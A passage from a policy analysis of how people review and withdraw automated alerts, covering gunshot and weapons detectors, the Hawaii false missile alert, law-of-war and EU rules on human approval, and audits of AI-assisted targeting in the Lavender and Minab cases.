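| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| A recorded outcome without such evidence | 37,274 | 74.3% |
| No usable outcome | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The 9.1 per cent figure counts every missing outcome as a failure to find evidence. The share would be 10.9 per cent if the alerts with missing outcomes resembled the others, and 26 per cent if officers had found evidence in all of them. The incomplete records therefore don't change the main result that most responses produced no documented evidence of a gun crime. According to Vice's *Police Are Using Gunshot Detection Tech to Justify Stop and Frisks*, police stopped 1,740 people in connection with alerts and recovered 152 guns, or one gun for every 330 alerts.

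These figures don't measure how often the microphones were wrong. Somebody may fire into the air and drive off, leaving nothing for officers to find in the dark. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the inspector general audited how the police used the company's tool, not how well it worked, and did so with incomplete data. Both points are fair, and the inspector general acknowledged the gaps in the data. But the same gaps make it hard to show that the tool was worth its cost. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the inspector general's warning that the department's record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis". Residents also depend on the microphones and the police together, so even a perfectly accurate detector does little for them if officers always arrive at an empty street.

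An unfounded gunshot alert can also affect people after the officers leave. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found evidence that some officers perceived and treated people differently in areas where alerts were frequent. An area can get a reputation for frequent alerts even if officers found no evidence of a crime. Withdrawing an unsupported alert should therefore include removing it from any count that officers use to judge a neighbourhood, or at least marking it there as unsupported.

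### Faster arrival and better outcomes

Suppose a gunshot detector gets officers to a street in four minutes, when a telephone call would have got them there in seven. If the gunman leaves within one minute, arriving three minutes sooner won't lead to an arrest at the scene, but it may save someone who is bleeding. An evaluation that reports only arrival times doesn't show whether arriving sooner saves lives.

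The first officer in the Kenwood case arrived two minutes after dispatch, which would look like a success if judged by response time alone. If the officers had taken longer, someone might have had time to tell them about the cancellation.

Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. The school had Omnilert, but no camera running the software had a view of the gun. Even if one had detected the gun at the first shot, a review as fast as the one at Kenwood would have finished after the last shot. An alert could still have brought an ambulance sooner or led staff to lock other rooms. Preventing the shooting would have required detecting the gun earlier, perhaps with a metal detector at the door.

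Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI weapons detection has prevented shootings in schools. This lack of evidence is only a weak argument against the technology, because school shootings are rare and a prevented one is hard to identify. The Baltimore County councilman who demanded a review after Kenwood said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. The public statement gives no details, so outsiders can't tell whether a person would have noticed the same danger without the software.

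A city could get better evidence by comparing similar shootings with and without a detector's alert. It would need to record when officers arrived, whether the victim survived and whether anyone was arrested. It should also record delays to other emergency calls, because officers sent to alerts might reach gunfire faster while someone reporting a burglary or an assault waited longer. Chicago had about 97 alerts a day. If two officers spent 20 minutes on each, a plausible figure assumed here for illustration, the alerts would take up about 65 officer-hours a day.

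### The Hawaii missile alert, 2018

On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state an alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and ended "This is not a drill." No sensor had detected a missile. The agency was running a drill during a shift change, and its supervisors had miscommunicated about the drill. The times below come from the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) by the FCC, the US communications regulator.

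| Time | What the agency did | Whom the message could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | Sent the false alert | Mobile phones, and radio and television audiences |
| 8:20 | Announced on social media that it was false | People who saw the post or heard about it |
| 8:45 | Sent a correction through the alert system | The same phones and broadcasters as the alert |

The officer could alert the whole state without a second person confirming the message. The FCC found that the agency realised the mistake "very quickly", so discovering it took little of the 38 minutes, but nobody had prepared a correction. Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul* (2018) reports that the state had begun its missile drills without a plan for cancelling an alert, so staff had practised only how to send one.

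The first denial also used a weaker channel than the alert. People had received the warning without asking for it, but had to look for the announcement that it was false. The official correction took longer to reach phones than the half-hour flight of a land-based missile, so some people in Hawaii may already have worked out that no missile was coming.

The agency responded by requiring two people to activate both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Whether this would have stopped the false alert depends on why the officer sent it. He said he had believed the attack was real, but Next TV's *FCC* reports that investigators could not tell whether this was true or whether he knew it was a drill and sent the alert by accident. A second person would probably catch an accidental click. If both people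 had misheard the same drill message, the second might have agreed with the first. The rule would also delay a real alert, and it does not speed up the correction of a false one.

AP's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* reports that the federal Homeland Security inspector general recommended that alert software include a preview and a way to cancel messages. A preview could help the sender notice that a test is about to go to the public. A cancel button is useful only if it also sends a correction, because people who have read a warning may still believe it after the sender deletes it.

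### A procedure for withdrawal

At Kenwood, several people treated an alert as settled when it wasn't. The word "verified" can add to this confusion. Omnilert's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had "verified" the image before the district assessed it, but the company had established only that the image looked like a gun. A label should therefore state who checked the alert and what they saw. The next table applies this to a school.

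| Status | Message | Recipients | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | "Possible gun in one image. Review under way." | The reviewer and staff near the camera | Look at more video; keep pupils away from the area |
| Verified | Who confirmed the gun, when and from what evidence | Police dispatcher and all school staff | Send officers; lock the building |
| Cancelled | "Reviewers found no gun. Stop the response." | Everyone who received the alert or a copy | Stop, acknowledge, and take any new evidence to the reviewer |

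Staff near the camera get the unverified alert because people could die if the gun is real and staff wait even two minutes. They can take precautions that are easy to reverse, much as American bomber crews started their engines in 1980 while others checked a missile warning. If the object turns out to be a clarinet, closing a corridor will have done little harm, but sending armed officers to a group of teenagers would be a more serious mistake.

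One named person on each shift should own the alert, with a deputy if that person can't be reached. The owner decides the alert's status, and everyone else sends evidence to the owner instead of starting a separate response. Someone who sees a pupil holding a gun should still call the police at once, because that is a new report rather than another opinion on the earlier image. The owner should be able to reopen a canceled alert, and should then tell the police why, because a reviewer can cancel a real alert by mistake. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is too strict because it would prevent the owner from correcting such a mistake.

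Recipients acknowledge a cancellation by pressing a button after reading it, because a delivery receipt shows only that the message reached the phone. The owner phones anyone who doesn't respond within a minute, starting with those who can send officers. At Kenwood, the owner would have reached the principal well before 7:17. The software should also put "cancelled" across the picture, so that anyone who opens the old link sees it. A screenshot taken earlier won't change, so the police dispatcher needs to ask callers whether they saw a gun themselves or received an alert, and to look up the alert's number before sending a car. Acknowledgements would become a nuisance if 15 people had to answer every false alarm, which is another reason to send unverified alerts to fewer people.

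A public warning agency can't have everyone in a state acknowledge a correction, but it can prepare the correction in advance, send it through every channel that carried the warning, and have broadcasters confirm that they aired it. The person on duty must be able to send the correction without first finding a senior official, once they have confirmed the mistake. In Hawaii, that meant establishing that the warning had come from a drill. If a sensor had raised the alarm, the agency would have needed to check with the military, because wrongly telling people to leave their shelters could kill them.

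Responders also need to know how often such alerts are wrong, with separate figures for verified and unverified alerts. For unverified alerts in Baltimore County, a message could say that fewer than one in 100 have needed police. For verified alerts, officers need the share in which someone found a weapon, which a district can calculate only if it records every outcome. Officers who are told that most alerts are false may carelessly approach a student who has a gun. They still need to respond, but the figure is a reason to study the picture and watch from a distance before approaching.

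A district can test all this by sending a practice alert, cancelling it after a minute and timing how long the last recipient takes to acknowledge the cancellation. At Kenwood, the reviewers cancelled the alert in about two minutes, but the principal didn't notice for at least 19 minutes. The practice alert must be clearly labelled and stay out of the police dispatch system, since Hawaii's false alarm also began as a drill.

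## What law and policy require of the person who approves

A school district can decide for itself who may cancel an alert, but an officer who approves a strike is bound by the law of armed conflict, which sets out what people must do before and during an attack. Most of these rules date from 1977 and contain nothing about confidence scores or review queues, so whoever specifies an approval step has to work out what the rules require of a person in front of a screen.

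### Duties before and during an attack

The fullest set of duties is in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object counts as one only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, as well as attacks that the attacker should expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 lists duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. The table applies these duties to the truck beside the farmhouse.

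| Duty | What the approver needs | In the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Evidence beyond the software's label, and a way to ask for more | The link to the ammunition store, and not only "truck, 0.87" |
| Take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon and method | More than one option | A smaller weapon, or a strike after the truck has moved on |
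| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | An estimate of who is nearby and of what the strike would achieve | The people in the farmhouse, and the military value of the shells |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | A working link to the crew | A call to hold fire when a child comes outside |

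Article 52 of the treaty also requires an attacker to presume that a school, a house or a place of worship is not in military use if there is doubt. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people. Neither article quantifies doubt, so an engineer can't derive an alert threshold from them. But a reviewer who runs out of time and still can't tell whether soldiers are using a school must presume that they aren't.

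The United States and Iran have signed the protocol without ratifying it, and Israel has not signed it. Many of the same duties still bind all three under customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to every state. A Red Cross study of customary law includes the main duties of Article 57, though the United States disputes parts of the study. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, also requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

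One person doesn't have to do all of this alone. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, commanders may rely on what others report, but even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information. An approval screen should therefore let the reviewer send a question back to the analyst as well as approve or reject. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack falls only on people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. A reviewer whose case disappears from the screen after approval has no practical way to cancel. The specification should name someone who can, and who still receives the sensor feed while the weapon is on its way.

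These duties apply whether software or a person found the target. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Corn says that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. In his view, the commander or the commander's advisers must know where the information came from, a standard that an officer who knows only that "the system" recommended a target could not meet.

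### "Feasible" and a self-imposed deadline

Britain understands "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several weapons treaties use nearly the same words. Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision. A Patriot crew with one minute therefore doesn't have to do what a planning staff can do in a week, but more was feasible for the people who had programmed the battery's criteria in advance.

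A deadline is harder to judge when the attacker chose it. In the earlier example, a headquarters with 1,000 cases a day and five reviewers on duty could give each case seven minutes instead of twenty. Whether it was "feasible" to spend the other thirteen minutes depends on how one interprets the word.

On a permissive reading of the law, the speed of an attack is a military consideration. A force that hits air defences, launchers and command posts within hours may win before the enemy can disperse or fire back, and a slower campaign could lead to more deaths, including among civilians. The law requires feasible precautions, not the best imaginable ones. A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It described the duty to verify targets as high but not absolute, and accepted that commanders need some discretion over how to use their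 resources.

On a strict reading, a commander can't create a shortage of time and then use it as an excuse. A check that takes thirteen more minutes is practically possible if the target will still be there and nobody suffers from the wait. The same committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. That duty begins long before the strike, so it should affect how many reviewers a headquarters has. General Michael Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, said in April 2026 that his command had built a system able to handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", according to Lyngaas. A force that designs a system for that rate can also plan for the staff needed to check the targets.

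A sensible middle course between the strict and permissive readings is to ask what would be lost by waiting to strike the particular target. Taken to its limit, the strict reading would condemn almost any offensive, since a force can nearly always attack more slowly, while the permissive reading could excuse almost any neglect, since more speed nearly always has some military use. If aircraft must pass an enemy radar at 4:00, a strike on the radar at 4:30 is useless, even though the attacker chose the hour. But a daily quota is a poor reason to spend less time checking a warehouse that will still be there next week. No court appears to have settled the question for AI-assisted targeting. A commander who relies on time pressure should at least record its cause before the strike.

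Even under the permissive reading, the word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify and to take precautions, but not the bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm. A short deadline may therefore excuse skipping a check that nobody had time to make, but it can't excuse a strike that the commander already expects to do excessive harm.

Better software can also make more checks feasible. Once a program can compare a target with public maps in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time for that check.

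### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons with autonomous functions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define them. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and mission. That is true, since a minute of review is too long for a gun defending a ship and may be too short for a strike on a house. But without a definition, an auditor can't fail an approval step by comparing it with the directive alone.

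Some other requirements are easier to check. The interface must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give feedback on the system's status. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment.

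For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review. A system that an operator supervises qualifies if it selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, to protect a staffed base, ship or vehicle from "time-critical or saturation attacks". Testing, legal review and the rule on human judgment still apply. The directive doesn't state how many seconds make an attack time-critical, so the exemption could cover both a missile five seconds from a ship and an object that a crew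 has a minute to examine. Aircraft are presumably equipment even with people inside, so the limit to equipment protects people less than it appears to.

Weapons that are only semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects their targets, also skip the senior review. This makes sense if the operator's choice is a real check. But it means senior officials look for proof of human judgment when a weapon can select its own targets, and not when an operator approves a long list that software drew up.

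Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. In 2026 an official told CNN that the Pentagon maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such requirement.

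### New doctrine and a missed deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the revision. The new text is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition, so outsiders know about the changes only from Bloomberg News, which reviewed them. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person monitoring an action that software has started can at most veto it. The chapter adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

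This is a forecast and does not remove human approval from any current system. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

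One passage suggests that AI can quickly corroborate data by comparing what several platforms collected. This comparison helps only if the platforms' errors are independent.

The next policy change, which could have included the guidelines, was a memorandum on AI in national security. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy organisation. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A veto could satisfy that definition.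 EPIC thinks the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and three months later no new directive appears to be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the latest plans for a new command for drones and robots. The plans include target dates for its commander, its career fields and its talks with Congress, but no revised autonomy policy. The Pentagon may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, a contractor or tester can work only from the 2023 version, and should ask the Pentagon in writing whether it still applies.

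### Ten projects under review

A policy also has little effect if development teams don't follow it. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, GAO surveyed one official from each project about six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo.

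| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said project requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the division that helps teams apply the tenets, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The first row is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has found risks may have looked harder than one that hasn't. The third row is more worrying for a reviewer, because if nobody monitors a deployed system, the error rate on the reviewer's screen may come from last year's tests in different weather.

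Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are. Some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey relied on officials' reports about their own work and didn't measure whether human approval caught mistakes. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI and resolve the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

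### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

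A News reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president explained that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". With a softer verb, they could agree to the work without accepting that it would lead to a treaty.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on binding rules. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It said the conference had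 missed an opportunity.

The United States and Russia opposed a binding text, and Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage, diplomats blamed the Russian delegation for deliberately dragging out the talks and said the Americans were seeking consensus. The report adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

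Opponents of a treaty reasonably argue that Article 57 already covers any attack, whatever the weapon. But Article 57 was written for people who plan or decide on an attack, and it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about the individual targets that a weapon will choose an hour later. A treaty could specify this. Its supporters could also negotiate it outside the convention, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would be faster, but the United States and Russia could stay out of the treaty, as they did with the mine ban.

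### Software that only recommends

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to a headquarters where a person clicks "approve" 1,000 times a day. The experts' 2025 draft text described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A system in which a person approves each strike would fall outside that description, even if each approval took only five seconds.

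An earlier version of the draft may have gone further. РБК-Україна reports that in September 2026 American and Russian delegates removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. This is a press account, and the successive drafts would be better evidence. If the report is accurate, the delegates removed the provision most relevant to decision-support software.

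Directive 3000.09 may not apply to headquarters software, because it covers only weapon systems. Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is any of these.

A few broader texts do cover such software, including a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which applies to decision support as well as weapons. Under the declaration, signatories should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. But the declaration isn't binding, and it doesn't require a force to check whether the training worked.

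The duties to verify, take precautions, weigh harm and cancel still apply because they concern the attack, not the tool. A commander who lacks time to meet them has a legal problem even if the software breaks no rule. This usually comes to light only after a strike, through an inquiry like the UN mission's into the bombing of a school at Minab. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that formal approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

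### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has more detailed rules for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

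The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state may waive this requirement by law if it considers two checks disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

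The Act requires two officers to verify each match separately, but it doesn't require them to use separate information, so the same blurred photograph may mislead both. If a system reports 300 matches in an eight-hour shift and both officers check them all, each has 96 seconds per match, with no breaks. The log would also show two confirmations if each officer had looked at the match for only five seconds.

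Many alert systems may fall outside Article 14. A camera that detects guns doesn't identify people, so the two-person rule wouldn't apply to it. It might still count as high-risk if it dispatches the police or sets their priorities, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services. A school could probably avoid that category by sending alerts only to its own reviewer.

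The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force borrows an army's face-matching software, the Act applies to the police use. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

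### No minimum time

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Where they mention time, it is mostly to prevent delay.

| Text | What it provides on time |
|---|---|
| Protocol I | Precautions must be "feasible" |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon must finish its engagements within the intended period |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter |
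| Pentagon counter-drone memo, September 2026 | Legal reviews of weapons should finish within ten days |
| EU AI Act | A recital, which explains the two-person rule, warns against unnecessary delays |

The counter-drone memo concerns getting equipment to units and doesn't change the rules for firing it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and an authority that rejects a request must sign an explanation. This is sound because a base without defences can lose people during legal review. But if approvals need no such explanation, a hurried official has a reason to approve a request.

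A single minimum review time for all military decisions would be a mistake. Twenty minutes would be fatal in missile defence, and reviewers who must wait before they can click don't necessarily look any harder. A workload limit for one kind of task is more practical, and medicine has a precedent. American federal rules allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 slides for signs of cervical cancer in 24 hours, and require at least eight hours for that many. That is an average of nearly five minutes a slide for people who, like target reviewers, search for something rare and serious.

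A legislature could require each headquarters to set such a limit for planned strikes, based on a test with inserted errors, and to report any day on which it exceeded the limit. The law would need an exception for emergencies, which a named officer would have to justify. An inspector could check compliance using the staff roster and the times when reviewers opened and closed each case.

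## Auditing approval after the event: Gaza and Minab

An inspector can check whether a headquarters kept to a workload limit from the times when reviewers opened and closed each case. Those times are weaker evidence that anyone made a decision, because a reviewer can leave a case open for five minutes and then click "approve" without looking at it. After a mistaken strike, an auditor also needs other records, most of which exist only if somebody arranged beforehand to keep them.

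### Records of a decision

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Times of arrival, opening, decision and action | The most time the reviewer can have spent | The reviewer may have been on the phone, or may have studied the case earlier |
| A copy of the screen, and a list of what the reviewer opened | What the reviewer could have noticed | It omits what colleagues said aloud |
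| The date of each image and report | The data age | A recent "last reviewed" date can hide an old image |
| The threshold and model version in force | How high a score had to be to reach the reviewer | The scores may not have been calibrated |
| Approvals and rejections by each reviewer | Whether the reviewer ever refused | Careless rejections look the same as careful ones |
| Doubts, who received them and who settled them | Whether the force knew something that the reviewer didn't | People often raise doubts by telephone |

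Review times are more informative across many cases than in one. If a reviewer approved 200 cases at steady intervals of 20 seconds, they were probably clicking through them. If they instead spent 15 seconds on most cases and 12 minutes on a few, they seem more likely to have been choosing which cases needed work. The auditor can then check whether the long reviews went to the doubtful cases.

The force has to save what the screen showed at the time of the decision, because a week later the software may have a new model and a new map. Interviews are a poor substitute because people can misremember, as the Vincennes crew did about the aircraft's altitude.

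A rejection rate sets an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer caught:

share of errors caught ≤ rejection rate / error rate

Suppose 10 in every 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects two. Even if both rejections were correct, the reviewer caught only a fifth of the errors and approved the other eight. But a higher rejection rate doesn't show that the reviewer caught more errors, because a reviewer who rejects ten may have caught all of them or none.

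To judge how old the data is, the auditor needs at least three dates: when a sensor recorded it, when somebody interpreted it and when somebody last checked the interpretation. If an analyst looks at a ten-year-old photograph and confirms that it shows a barracks, the file may be marked "reviewed this year", although nobody has looked at the site itself for a decade.

Auditors have to look for doubts beyond the reviewer's screen. A reviewer may truthfully say that they saw no warning, even though an analyst in another office had written one. That may clear the reviewer, but it raises the question of why the warning never reached them.

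### Lavender

Few of these records are public for any war, so the best-known dispute about rapid approval, over the Israeli system Lavender, rests on interviews and official statements. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak flagged about 37,000 people. According to the officers, a check of several hundred of those flagged found that about 10 per cent were mistakes. The army then allowed wide use of the list, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

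The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The military also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Those statements are partly compatible, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. But they conflict over what the software produced. If it scored people on how likely they were to be militants, it was making a prediction, even if the military calls it something else.

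If the figures are accurate, a headquarters would be tempted to keep reviews short because of the time saved. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 1,500 shifts. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

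The check's narrow scope was a more serious weakness than its 20-second length, which drew most of the attention. Officers checked that the target was male. Hamas's fighters are men, so a woman's voice on the phone would reveal one kind of mistake. But a policeman, a rescue worker or a man using a phone that once belonged to a militant would pass the check, and Abraham's sources described errors of this kind. Spending five minutes on the same check would not have protected these men any better.

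Later reporting disputes the 20-second figure and stresses the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The dispute over time may be about when the timing starts and stops, as with claims about fast targeting. An officer may have spent 20 seconds on a file that another office had studied for an hour, or on one that nobody had studied. Abraham's account suggests that at least some officers were given files nobody had studied, but six people's accounts are too few to show what was typical across an army.

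The confidence threshold probably mattered more. If the reviewer checks only whether the target is male, nearly all the software's other mistakes get through, so the threshold largely determines the error rate. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people flagged kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. An error rate measured at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at another. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 people score above 80 and that 10 per cent of them are mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 people, of whom 25 per cent are mistakes because the evidence against them is weaker. The list now contains 6,250 mistakes, or 17 per cent, but officers may still be quoting the 10 per cent they found at the old threshold.

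The military could settle most of this from its own logs, if it kept them.

| Question | Record needed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Did approval take 20 seconds? | Opening and closing times from every office that handled the file | Whether a longer review came before the short one |
| Did the software predict who was a militant? | Its inputs and outputs on a given date | Whether it scored people whom no analyst had listed |
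| Was the error rate 10 per cent? | The sample and the evidence used to check it | Whether the checkers had a source that the software lacked |
| What confidence did commanders accept? | A dated list of thresholds, with names | Who accepted which error rate, and when |
| Did reviewers stop mistakes? | Rejections, with reasons | The largest share of errors they can have caught |

The third row could affect the assessment most. If the checkers compared Lavender's output with the same intelligence files that the software had used, mistakes in those files could have led them to mark wrong identifications as correct, and the true error rate would be above 10 per cent. Israel could let outsiders with security clearance examine the logs without publishing names or sources. Until someone examines them, the 20-second figure rests on credible testimony about some officers' work, and the average approval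 time across the whole system is unknown.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and much of what is known about the attack comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's longest account, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), appeared in the Los Angeles Times. According to these officials, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

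Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators 157. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, carried by Gulf News. The prosecutor's and investigators' counts are probably the closest to the true toll because they nearly agree, but nobody has published a final count.

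The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. The next table compares changes at the site with the American records. Several dates are approximate because they come from satellite images.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall goes up between the building and the compound | An IRGC naval facility |
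| 2016 | The school is operating | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | No change |
| 2019 | The school is open | An analyst notes changes to the building, in a tool with no link to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | The school is open | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody corrects the database |
| February 2026 | Children are in class | Staff load the site into Maven as an IRGC facility |

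The date of the wall comes from Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The opening date comes from UN investigators. Bloomberg described the analyst's note in June in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The targeting database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. It also holds the no-strike lists, so one correct entry could have moved the school from a target list to a no-strike list. At least two of the tools analysts use to record remarks about images have historically not been connected to it. The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing MIDB.

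Outdated target records were a well-known problem. According to a former senior intelligence official, some records for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, when relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets there, which took more than a year. No comparable effort corrected the Minab record before the war with Iran.

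### From the database to the strike

Early in 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking them against an operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

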